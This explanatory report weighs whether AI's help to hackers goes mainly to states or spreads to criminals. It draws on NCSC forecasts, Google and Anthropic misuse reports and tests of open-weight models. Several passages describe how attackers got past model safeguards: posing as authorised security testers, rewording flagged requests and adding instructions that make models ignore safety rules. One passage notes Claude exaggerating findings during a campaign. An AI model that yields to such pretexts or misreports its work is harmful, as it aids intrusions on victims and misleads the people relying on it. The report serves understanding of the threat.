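# Will AI's help to hackers go mainly to well-resourced states?

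## What counts as uplift, and whom did the NCSC expect to gain?

Hacking means entering other people's computers or networks without permission, usually to spy, steal, extort money or cause disruption. Attackers increasingly use AI models for parts of this work, mainly large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can write prose and computer code. The models make some hacking tasks faster or cheaper, and they let some people attempt attacks they couldn't before. Governments and security researchers disagree about who benefits most. Some expect the most advanced uses to remain limited to a handful of governments, because they require money, data and expertise. Others expect freely downloadable models and a busy criminal market to make the same capability available to almost anyone who wants it.

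In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave official support to the case that AI's help to hackers will go mainly to well-resourced states. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. It advises British organisations on security, helps them through serious attacks, and has published three assessments of what AI will do for attackers. Its analysts combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources, so they have evidence that outsiders can't see or use to check the forecasts.

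### Attackers and the stages of an intrusion

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024, sorts attackers into three classes. The top class is highly capable states, which have ample resources and great skill in both AI and hacking. The second class includes other capable states, companies that sell hacking tools and services to governments, and organised criminal groups. These attackers know how to hack but have less to spend. The bottom class is novices: opportunistic criminals, less skilled hackers-for-hire, and hacktivists, who hack for a political cause.

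An intrusion usually has several stages. The first is reconnaissance, which is research on the target to find a way in. Many attackers then get in through social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving something away. The most common form is phishing, which uses a deceptive message to persuade someone to click a link or type in a password. Spear-phishing is phishing aimed at a particular person.

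Attackers can also get in through software flaws. An exploit is code or a method that takes advantage of one. A flaw that has no fix yet, usually because the software's maker doesn't know about it, is a zero-day. Once the maker issues a fix, the flaw becomes a known vulnerability, and only systems without the fix remain open to it. Attackers also need malware, or harmful software, to run on the machines they reach. Once inside, they move from the first machine to more valuable ones (lateral movement) and copy data out (exfiltration). Criminals often finish with ransomware, malware that locks a victim's data until the victim pays.

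### Four meanings of "mainly"

Uplift is how much AI improves what a given attacker can do. The claim that "uplift goes mainly to states" can mean at least four different things, and it could be true in some of these senses and false in others.

As an invented example, suppose an attack has five stages, all of which must succeed, and an attacker has the same chance *p* at each. If the stages are independent, the chance that the attack succeeds is *p*⁵. Now suppose AI raises a novice's chance at each stage from 0.2 to 0.5, and an expert's from 0.8 to 0.9.

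| Invented figures | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per stage, without AI | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chance per stage, with AI | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Chance of overall success, without AI | 0.00032 | 0.33 |
| Chance of overall success, with AI | 0.031 | 0.59 |
| Relative gain | about 98-fold | about 1.8-fold |
| Absolute gain per attempt | 0.031 | 0.26 |
| Attackers, making one attempt each | 1,000 | 10 |
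| Added successes | about 31 | about 2.6 |

Relative gain is uplift as a multiple of the attacker's starting ability, and by this measure the novice gains far more because the improvements at each stage compound. AI multiplies the novice's chance at each stage by 2.5, which over five stages gives 2.5⁵, or about 98. The expert's chance at each stage was already close to 1, so it can only grow by a factor of 1.125, and 1.125⁵ is about 1.8.

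Absolute gain is the added chance of success per attempt. The expert gains 26 percentage points, more than eight times the novice's 3, even though the novice's chance improves 98-fold, because the novice starts from almost nothing. A government worried about a single high-value network would care more about the expert's gain.

The answer changes again if we measure each group's share of all added attacks, because there are many more novices than experts. In this example, novices add more successes in total once they outnumber experts by about 8.5 to 1. At 100 to 1, they account for 92% of the added successes. Without AI, the 1,000 novices would have had about a third of one success in total, and the experts about three.

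Finally, "mainly" can refer to operations that only one class of attacker can carry out. Suppose the attack has a sixth stage, such as finding a zero-day in well-defended software, and AI raises the expert's chance of completing that stage from 0 to 0.1 but leaves the novice's at 0. The expert now succeeds about 6% of the time at an attack that was impossible before. Novices still can't succeed, however many of them try.

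The example counts every success as equal, though one might be a hijacked email account and another a power cut. With the five-stage figures, the average expert success would have to do about 12 times the harm of the average novice success for the experts' added harm to match the novices'. The example also treats the stages as independent, which real stages aren't, and ignores that an attacker who fails at one can often try again. It holds attempts fixed at one each, though AI may raise the number, and it leaves out defenders' use of AI.

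### The January 2024 assessment

British intelligence analysts use set terms for probability, defined in the government's guidance, *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). A remote chance means up to about 5%, highly unlikely 10–20%, unlikely 25–35%, a realistic possibility 40% to just under 50%, likely 55–75%, highly likely 80–90%, and almost certain 95% or more. A "realistic possibility" is therefore slightly less likely than not, which is more specific than the phrase's ordinary meaning. The guidance also describes a separate rating of high, moderate or low confidence, based on how solid the basis for a judgement is. The NCSC did not attach a confidence rating to its AI judgements in 2024 or 2025.

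The core of the NCSC paper is a table grading the uplift each class would get over the following two years. The version below converts its grades to numbers: 0 for no uplift, 1 for minimal, 2 for moderate, 3 for plain "uplift" and 4 for significant.

| Stage | Novices | Middle class | Highly capable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Phishing, other social engineering and passwords | 4 (from low base) | 3 | 3 |
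| Malware and exploits | 2 (from low base) | 1 | No grade, only a "realistic possibility" of uplift |
| Lateral movement | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exfiltration | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The table gives novices a higher uplift grade than highly capable states in reconnaissance and phishing, the same grade in exfiltration, and a lower one only in lateral movement. Novices also get the table's only "significant uplift". This may surprise readers who know the paper only for its claim that states are best placed. The remark "from low base" suggests that the analysts were grading something close to relative gain, where a weak attacker has the most room to improve.

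The row on tools is harder to interpret. The NCSC gave novices a moderate uplift, but for states it gave a probability instead of a size. Yet its analysts wrote in the text that malware development, exploit development and lateral movement would keep relying on human expertise, and that any limited uplift would highly likely go only to attackers who were already capable. The two statements are consistent if the novices' uplift means getting basic malware to work at all and the text is about advanced malware. That's a guess, because the NCSC didn't explain the difference.

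Lateral movement may matter more than its single row suggests, because a lack of improvement at one stage limits the chance of completing the whole attack. If the novice in the invented example still has a 0.2 chance of success at one stage but rises to 0.5 at the other four, the chance of overall success with AI is 0.0125 instead of 0.031, and 1,000 novices add about 12 successes instead of 31. But many crimes don't need every stage. Someone who wants to take over email accounts can stop after the phishing, and the NCSC expected novices to compromise more devices and accounts.

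In the last row of its table, on implications, the NCSC called states best placed to use AI in advanced operations, and it explained why in the text. The analysts thought AI could produce malware that current security filters would miss, but only if it was trained on good exploit data. There was a realistic possibility that highly capable states had collections of malware large enough for this. Sophisticated use also took expertise, equipment, time and money. The NCSC therefore concluded that highly capable states were almost certainly better placed than anyone else, and that more sophisticated uses were highly likely to stay with attackers who had the data, skill and resources. Established organised crime groups were still likely to have enough data and money for some uplift.

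"Best placed" is a comparison, so it could be 95% likely even if nobody gained much. The NCSC gave lower odds, 40–50%, to the specific mechanism, a state training a model on its private stock of malware. That mechanism matters only if attackers have to train their own models. A general-purpose model that had already learned to write good exploits from public code would make the private stock much less valuable. The NCSC partly anticipated this. It noted that publicly available models already largely spared attackers from building their own, especially for simple work such as spear-phishing. It also made its forecast conditional on no major breakthrough in AI over the two years, and named malware and zero-day development as the areas that a breakthrough would affect.

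The NCSC also saw a realistic possibility that the states' advantage would erode over time, with data, expertise and money mattering less as better models spread. It gave the same odds to states having the malware collections. It was much surer about the criminal market, where capable groups would almost certainly sell AI-enabled tools, putting improved capability in the hands of "anyone willing to pay". The material for training attackers' AI would also almost certainly improve as they stole more data.

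Both camps can therefore quote the same paper accurately. The NCSC expected highly capable states to have the best access to the most advanced operations, but it expected novices to make the largest relative gains and to add to the volume of successful attacks. It titled its press release *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI*, leading with ransomware rather than states.

### How the view moved, 2025 to 2026

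The NCSC published its next assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, on 7 May 2025. It included a firmer judgement on advanced operations, that in the near term only highly capable states with the necessary investment, training data and expertise would be able to use AI's full potential. The 2024 assessment had rated the equivalent judgement "highly likely" and had not limited it to states. The 2025 judgement used no probability term. The new assessment also dropped the table of attacker classes and the mention of malware collections, but kept "quality training data" as a requirement.

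The NCSC's focus also moved from phishing to software flaws. It now expected the most significant development to come from AI that helps people find vulnerabilities and write exploits for them. Skilled attackers who could adapt AI models or build their own would highly likely get better at finding zero-days. The NCSC expected a broader gain in the use of known vulnerabilities. AI tools would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting these, and so increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes. The time between a flaw's announcement and its first exploitation had already shrunk to days.

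The NCSC thought most other attackers would use or repurpose commercial and open-source models. It judged that capable open models likely lowered the barrier to building similar models and specialised tools. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of these models, more exactly called open-weight models, outside the developer's monitoring. Skilled criminals would highly likely work on bypassing the safeguards of available models, and would rent out the results "as a service" to novices. The NCSC expected novices to use them for opportunistic information gathering and disruption, which is much less than it expected from states.

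The 2025 paper also forecast that fully automated, start-to-finish advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027, and that skilled people would have to stay involved. This matters to the dispute because as long as an advanced attack needs a skilled person, access to a good model can't turn a novice into an expert. The forecast already looks shakier. On 1 December 2026, the NCSC posted *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* in reaction to a test in which two frontier models (the most capable of their time) hacked a simulated company network from start to finish. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* describes the test. The network followed many good security practices but had no security team watching for intruders. The analysts did warn in 2025 that technical surprise was likely.

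By then the NCSC had updated its view. Its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (November 2026) extends the projections to 2028. The agency's Annual Review, published on 3 November, covers the year to the end of August 2026 and includes a chapter on AI, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026). In that chapter, the agency judged that AI is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile activity, but unlikely to fundamentally change attackers' aims.

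Constantin (2026), in the press report *NCSC annual review*, writes that the NCSC judged AI will almost certainly be a force multiplier for skilled operators. The agency named China as the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure, such as power and water, and thought it highly likely that China intends to. It also expected China, Russia and other states to use AI routinely in their cyber operations by 2028. These judgements fit the idea that capable attackers get the larger absolute gain, but they don't settle who will add the most attacks, and "best placed" only compares China with other states.

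States do carry out most cyber attacks on UK infrastructure. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, takes its headline figure from Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive. That figure covers attacks made with or without AI, so it doesn't show whether states gain the most from AI. If states were responsible for three quarters of the attacks both before and after AI, they would have gained no more in proportion than other attackers.

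The Annual Review's account of how attackers get in fits less well with the case that AI will mainly help states. According to Constantin, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a remote-access service. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that state-linked hackers also often got in through internet-facing applications, using flaws for which a fix already existed. If even states mostly use common methods, exclusive access to advanced techniques gives them less of an advantage than it seems to, at least against badly maintained systems. Those are also the systems where AI that speeds up the exploitation of known flaws would help less skilled attackers most.

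AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the NCSC expected attackers to use AI more to scale up existing techniques than to find new vulnerabilities. But the same article describes a rush the week before to install urgent updates, after AI had helped to find two new critical flaws in a programming language behind 70% of the world's websites. Attackers can use a published fix to work out how to attack machines that don't have it yet. Horne, whom Martin quotes, spoke of vendors fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. At that point experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation, though by 24 November the NCSC was reporting a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks.

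The biggest change since 2024 concerns malware. In its first assessment, the NCSC used advanced malware generation as its example of what highly capable states could do with AI and others mostly could not. By November 2026, as both Constantin and Martin report, the agency thought it highly likely (80–90%) that AI-powered malware would feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. "AI-powered" is a loose term, and it may cover malware much cruder than the filter-evading kind the analysts had in mind in 2024. Even so, ransomware is mostly a criminal business, so the forecast is hard to reconcile with a world in which the serious benefits stay with a few governments.

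## Whom do AI companies catch using their models for hacking?

AI companies can watch some misuse as it happens, because attackers type their requests into the companies' own systems. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft published an early list of five offending groups, two linked to China and one each to Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups had used OpenAI's models to look up public information, translate text and write or fix simple code, and neither company reported a new kind of attack. OpenAI gave a similar account in October 2025, writing that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster and weren't getting new offensive abilities from its models.

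All five groups on the 2024 list worked for states, but this is weak evidence that states gain most from AI. Microsoft, which sells security software and runs email for many of the organisations that hackers target, already tracked all five. A search for known state hackers would produce such a list even if criminals gained more. Google and Anthropic have since published many more cases, including criminal ones, so their reports allow a better comparison of states and criminals.

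### Google: from saving time to automated attacks

Google's Threat Intelligence Group sees what people ask Gemini, Google's AI model, and shuts down accounts it links to attacks. It also reads criminal forums and gets evidence from Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins at organisations.

In January 2025 the group found attackers using Gemini mostly to save time. Later that year Joyce, Google's vice-president for threat intelligence, wrote in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools* that attackers were moving towards trying out AI-enabled malware in live operations.

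The most serious case of malware using AI in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) came from APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government. APT28 attacked Ukrainian targets with a program that got commands from an open-weight model while it ran, which Google had never seen before in a live operation. But the commands only gathered information about the computer and copied documents, and a competent programmer could have written them into the malware in advance. Another program, whose file names suggested that criminals had written it, was designed to have Gemini keep rewriting its code so that antivirus software wouldn't recognise it. It was unfinished and couldn't break into anything.

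States seem to have gained more from ordinary assistance. A suspected Chinese group asked Gemini for help at most stages of an intrusion, including with cloud systems it didn't know well. An Iranian group that had relied on public hacking tools began to develop its own malware, using Gemini for research, and Google called this an evolution in the group's capability. The Iranian group also made a beginner's mistake by giving Gemini a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

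### The criminal zero-day

The most important case for the NCSC's expectation appeared in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* on 11 May 2026. For the first time, Google's analysts had found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that they believed was developed with AI. The exploit belonged to criminals whom Google described as "prominent" and who were jointly planning to attack many targets at once. It bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular tool for managing computer systems, but only worked for someone who already had a valid password. Google alerted the software's maker and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it started.

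Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped both to find the flaw and to turn it into a working exploit, though it didn't think the model was Gemini. The script had far more explanatory comments than attackers usually write, a tidy textbook style, and an invented severity score for the flaw. The type of flaw also fits AI involvement. The code ran without errors, but the programmer had made a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, which left a security gap. Conventional scanning tools mostly look for crashes and known bad patterns, while language models are better at detecting when one part of a program contradicts the purpose of another.

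This is stronger evidence that a model wrote the script than that a model found the flaw. If a skilled hacker had found the flaw alone and then asked a model to write the code, the script would have contained the same comments and invented score.

Still, if Google is right, the case counts against the January 2024 assessment. The NCSC had thought that states' private malware collections might give them an edge in sophisticated uses of AI, but these criminals apparently managed without such a collection. State-linked hackers may not need one either. Google saw attackers experimenting with an archive of more than 85,000 past vulnerability cases, which a Chinese bug-reporting platform had collected between 2010 and 2016 and which anyone can download. They gave the archive to an existing model as reference material, without training a new one.

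The case is only limited evidence against the NCSC's forecast, though. Prominent criminals planning a mass attack belong in the forecast's middle category of attackers, not among the novices, and the forecast ran only to January 2026. The case does undermine the stronger idea that only governments would have AI-assisted zero-days.

Google's evidence shows much less about uplift, because nobody outside the group knows what its members could have done without AI. If they had found zero-days before or could afford to buy them, AI saved them time or money. If they had never been able to find one, AI gave them an ability they lacked.

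In the same report, Google described sustained work on vulnerabilities by groups linked to China and North Korea. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Google thought the group's arsenal would have been impractical to manage without AI. That is a real gain for a state, but mainly because it can work at a larger scale. States did the most methodical research Google described, but the most novel AI-assisted exploit it had found as of May 2026 came from criminals.

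### Agents, and the first attack without a human

Google's next two reports were about AI agents, which are models that use software tools and take many steps on their own. In September 2026 it described a criminal who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to steal passwords and other credentials from elsewhere. According to CyberInsider, the criminal combined an AI coding assistant, a prompt and prepared instructions, and had the operation built and running in under six hours. The agents took thousands of credentials, fixing errors and changing their internet addresses as they went. Google's analysts were struck by the speed and by how little supervision the agents needed, though they saw nothing new in the hacking techniques.

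ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* adds that Google normally associates this speed and scale with larger, better-resourced groups. The headline of Townsend (2026) makes a stronger claim: *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. The criminal did gain reach, since the agents attacked a great many targets quickly. But the case is no evidence that the criminal could get into one well-defended government network and stay there unnoticed, which takes a different skill. It still counts against the expectation that states will lead in every use of AI. In the same report, Google described a China-linked espionage group that was trying to design its own hacking agent and, as far as Google could see, never succeeded.

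On 16 November, Google reported what it believes was the first attack in which AI ran every stage with no person involved. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that watches for fixes to widely used software, works out the flaw from each fix, writes an exploit and launches it. People had still built the system and connected it to AI models, some commercial and some running on the hackers' own machines. Because the system starts from published fixes, it attacks known vulnerabilities, which is easier than finding zero-days. As of September, Google had not seen anyone fully automate the discovery and use of zero-days against real targets.

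Google did not name a group or state behind the hacking. The code contained Russian-language comments, and stolen data pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. One script deleted other attackers' tools from the machines it reached. Criminals competing for the same victims have an obvious reason to do this, but it doesn't prove that these hackers were criminals. Google stressed the "low barrier to entry" and expected others to copy the approach.

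Otto also reports that these tools work fast but leave plenty of traces. Those traces can ruin an operation for a spy, who usually wants to stay in a network for months, but they matter less to an extortionist, who will announce the break-in anyway. At this stage, full automation probably suits criminals better than it suits the most careful states, though states are clearly interested. Google saw a China-linked group building an automated attack system, probably for espionage. Other attackers used agentic offensive frameworks, which let an AI model carry out a chain of hacking steps by itself, against an American aerospace organisation and targets across Asia. Many of these frameworks began as tools for authorised security testing.

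### Anthropic: lone criminals and a Chinese espionage campaign

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has no equivalent of Mandiant, so it mostly sees what happens in Claude accounts. There it can see the instructions, the code, and often the stolen data. In 2025 it reported that a criminal and a state had used the same product for similar work within a few months of each other.

In the criminal case, described in the August report (Anthropic, 2025), one operator used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money, sometimes more than $500,000, to keep it private. Claude helped with reconnaissance, breaking into networks and choosing what to take. It also went through the victims' finances to decide how much to demand and wrote alarming ransom notes (Security Boulevard, *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks*,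 2025). The operator supplied the plan and a file of preferred methods, so they probably weren't a complete beginner.

A second criminal in the August report sold ransomware to other criminals for between $400 and $1,200 and, in Anthropic's judgement, couldn't have made the encryption or evasion features work without Claude. The NCSC had expected AI to give novices only a moderate uplift in malware, from a low base, but this person apparently went from being unable to make working ransomware to selling it.

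The state case followed in November 2025, when Anthropic attributed a hacking campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had tricked Claude into believing it was doing defensive testing for a security company. CYFIRMA's *The Large-Scale AI-Powered Cyberattack* (2025) reports nearly thirty targets, including technology and chemical companies, financial institutions and government bodies. The hackers got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, built the software that directed Claude, and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes exaggerated what it had found or reported passwords that didn't work.

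The two attackers' success rates can't be compared. The Chinese group succeeded against a few of its thirty targets, but the extortionist's 17 are all victims, and nobody has published how many other organisations the extortionist tried. The state's targets may also have been much harder to hack. It is more useful to compare what people supplied. The Chinese group brought a purpose-built system and a list of valuable targets, while the extortionist used a commercial product and a file of instructions. Both let Claude do most of the hands-on work. If the state had an advantage, it was more in planning and engineering than in access to a better model.

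Anthropic's newest report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, the report concludes that AI has removed the skill advantage that once separated state hackers from lone criminals. The cases include both a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and break-ins by people affiliated with ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment. In another case, Chinese undergraduates were running what CyberScoop calls an "exploit foundry", producing exploits in quantity. Students have few resources, but these may have been very skilled, and exploits made by students can still end up with a government.

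Even if the skill gap has closed as far as Anthropic thinks, states keep advantages that AI models don't provide. They can wait years for a result, draw on other intelligence about a target, and protect their hackers from arrest. If criminals matched states in skill, they would have made the larger relative gain, but that wouldn't let them do everything a state can.

Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that technical skill no longer separates low-risk from high-risk attackers, but that orchestration does, meaning how well someone organises AI and other tools into a working operation. The Chinese campaign and the six-hour credential theft both fit this conclusion. It also makes it harder to predict who will benefit most in the long term, because orchestration takes expertise to build but is then mostly software,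 which is easy to copy.

### From published cases to uplift

These reports cover selected cases, not a representative sample. The 832 accounts are only those that Anthropic had enough detail to assess thoroughly, according to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026). People who asked Claude for a little help and left are therefore probably missing. Anthropic introduced its September 2026 cases as its most notable ones rather than as typical misuse. A year earlier, it had suggested that its case studies probably reflected wider patterns. That may be true of the attackers' methods, but the case studies are a much less reliable guide to how many attackers of each kind there are.

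The cases a company catches and publishes could give a distorted picture of who uses its model for hacking. To take invented numbers, suppose 20 state groups and 2,000 criminals do so. The company already tracks the state groups and catches half of them, but it catches only 2% of the criminals. If it publishes every state case and a tenth of the criminal ones, its reports will cover 10 state groups and 4 criminals.

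| Invented figures | State groups | Criminals |
|---|---|---|
| Using the model for hacking | 20 | 2,000 |
| Caught | 10 | 40 |
| Published | 10 | 4 |

States make up 1% of the users here and 71% of the published cases. The bias could also run the other way, with published cases undercounting states, because careful attackers are harder to catch and a state can run an open-weight model on its own or hacked computers, where no AI company sees the prompts. ITPro reports that a China-linked group attacking American medical facilities ran a model inside cloud systems it had hacked. Criminals can do the same, so AI companies miss an unknown amount of activity by both states and criminals.

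Even a perfect count of the hackers who use AI wouldn't measure how much it helps them. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, told ITPro that we can now assume all attackers use AI in some capacity. If so, we can tell almost nothing about a group's gains just from knowing that it uses AI. Only a few of the published cases include any evidence of what the attacker could have done without it. These are the ransomware seller, the Iranian group's move to its own malware, and perhaps APT45's exploit testing. The first involves a criminal with little skill, and the other two involve state groups. Three cases are far too few to say which side gained more, and in each one the company is judging from the outside what the attacker could have managed alone.

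Google has a good reply to part of this, because incident responders start from the victim and can find an attack whichever model the attacker used. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Google's Mandiant draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Google found the criminal zero-day even though it didn't think Gemini was involved. It also identified the open-weight model behind the Russian malware and found the fully automated attack, which ran partly on models that the hackers hosted themselves.

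But investigators see only the victims who call them, and a small business that loses its email accounts to a novice is unlikely to hire Mandiant. Investigators also have to recognise AI's part from what the attacker leaves behind. They recognised it in the zero-day from wordy comments and an invented severity score, both of which a more careful group would have deleted.

Counting attacks avoids that problem but doesn't show what caused them. Otto reports that Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI is an obvious possible cause, but the totals don't separate states from criminals. Counts of exploits are even less reliable. After the makers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within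 days. AI probably wrote most of them, and most didn't work.

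## Do open-weight models and criminal markets spread the capability?

The argument that open-weight models and criminal markets spread the capability has four steps. A frontier model gains a new ability, and some months later an open-weight model has it too. Skilled people build that model into a tool that needs little guidance. They then sell the tool or give it away to people who couldn't have built it. If every step holds, a novice ends up with roughly what only the best-equipped attackers had a few months before. The NCSC accepted part of this argument in 2025, when it judged it highly likely that the spread of AI-enabled tools would give more state and non-state attackers the means to break into networks with AI.

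### The first criminal chatbots

Criminals tried the last two steps in 2023, when the free models were still weak. That July the email security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot that a forum user was selling as a ChatGPT without limits for about €60 a month and up. It ran on GPT-J, a free model from 2021, and the seller claimed to have trained it further on material about malware. SlashNext's researchers had it write an email pressing an employee to pay a fake invoice and found the result disturbingly persuasive. At least one buyer complained that the product wasn't worth the money. The service closed in August, after the journalist Brian Krebs named a man behind it. FraudGPT went on sale the same summer for $200 a month. Its seller made bigger promises, including undetectable malware, and claimed thousands of sales. It remains unclear which model FraudGPT ran on.

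The WormGPT name stayed in use after the original product was gone. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two newer chatbots with that name and found that one ran on Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The sellers had added instructions that made the models ignore their safety rules. Sellers like these can spread abilities that mainstream models already have, but they don't add much of their own.

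The security company Sophos read several criminal forums in 2023 and again in January 2025. Both times it found a lot of scepticism about AI, and the people who did use it mostly did so for spam, research and routine coding. This is weak evidence about the best criminals, who have good reasons not to describe their methods on a forum. It is better evidence about ordinary forum users, whom the fourth step is about.

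Europol, the European Union's police agency, was more alarmed in its two main threat assessments of 2025, though its evidence was mostly about fraud. It described criminals using AI to tailor deceptive messages to their victims and to automate parts of the work. When it described break-ins, it focused on stolen passwords, malware that collects them, and brokers who sell access to hacked networks, none of which requires AI. So as of mid-2025 there was decent evidence that AI was helping criminals deceive people, but much less that it was helping them hack computers.

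### How far behind are open-weight models?

The free models then improved greatly. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion parameters, compared with 6 billion for GPT-J. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained it to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. It scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. This worried Z.ai enough that it held back the parameters for two weeks while selected security partners tried the model. It then released them under a licence that lets almost anyone use and change them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

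Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures how far an open model lags by finding a closed model that scored about the same and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only matched a model from almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index by the research group Epoch AI. The NCSC has used a figure of four to six months.

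The delay was less than five months for one important ability, building sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general sale (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, call it the first model that could do this in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They found that GLM-5.3 was also strong at it, though not necessarily as good.

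A model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint British and American test of how far a model gets in developing an exploit, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Kimi K3 nevertheless beat GLM-5.2, until then the best open model for hacking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two models succeeded in every completed run in the simulated company network that prompted the NCSC's post of 1 December, while a slightly older model never did.

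Attackers who download a model escape most of its safeguards. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in this comparison, but AISI had a similar experience with earlier open models. Those models occasionally refused a task, and AISI's testers just asked again.

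Closed models haven't always been much of an obstacle either. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes how one hacker used two of them, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. His instructions were often vague, and he carelessly edited his CV on a hacked server he was using for the attacks. He told the models that he was doing authorised testing. They flagged a total of ten requests in more than 1,000 sessions, and each time he got the request through with milder wording. Uren thinks an open model running on the hacker's own machine could now do the same work. If so, the main effect of open models on this kind of crime is to make it harder to monitor, since closed models already make it possible.

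### Artex and the rise in autumn 2026

The third and fourth steps happened quickly in the second half of 2026. On 24 November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks, which Google had also seen attackers use. The NCSC blamed the rise largely on the wide availability of these frameworks, together with cheap, capable open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial models. Some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*).

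The NCSC saw Artex more than any other framework. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, reports that Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer, published it for free in August. It works with almost any language model and turns a goal in ordinary words into commands that AI agents carry out. After attackers abused it, Li took it down in October and denied responsibility for their crimes. By then other people had copies, and a paid version was on sale. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the takedown. Some of those belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

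The FBI warned on 13 November that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, a free program. Thieves used it against South Korean financial institutions and took personal data on about 67,000 people. Another attack went through ConnectWise, a company that sells software for managing other organisations' computers, and led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 of its customers' systems, according to Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026). Microsoft blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for the ConnectWise attack. Since states and thieves both use Artex, it can't be what gives states an advantage. But a state may keep better tools for harder targets and use a public one where it doesn't mind getting caught.

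Some attackers already choose cheap models over stronger ones, so they aren't waiting for open models to catch up with the frontier. Artex can use the best commercial models, but the FBI found that attackers mostly ran it with Chinese ones, above all the small, cheap Flash models from the company DeepSeek. The FBI attributed this to the models' balance of ability and price, and to a lack of visible refusals when the attacker described the work as security testing. In AISI's tests, a long run against a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far.

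Hackers who want a commercial model can steal access to one. Greig reports that Amazon found groups with links to China using Artex to collect the digital keys that customers use to pay for AI models. The groups used the stolen keys to pay for agents that searched for more keys. Stolen access lets hackers use any model on general sale without the months of delay, though the provider can watch the account and close it.

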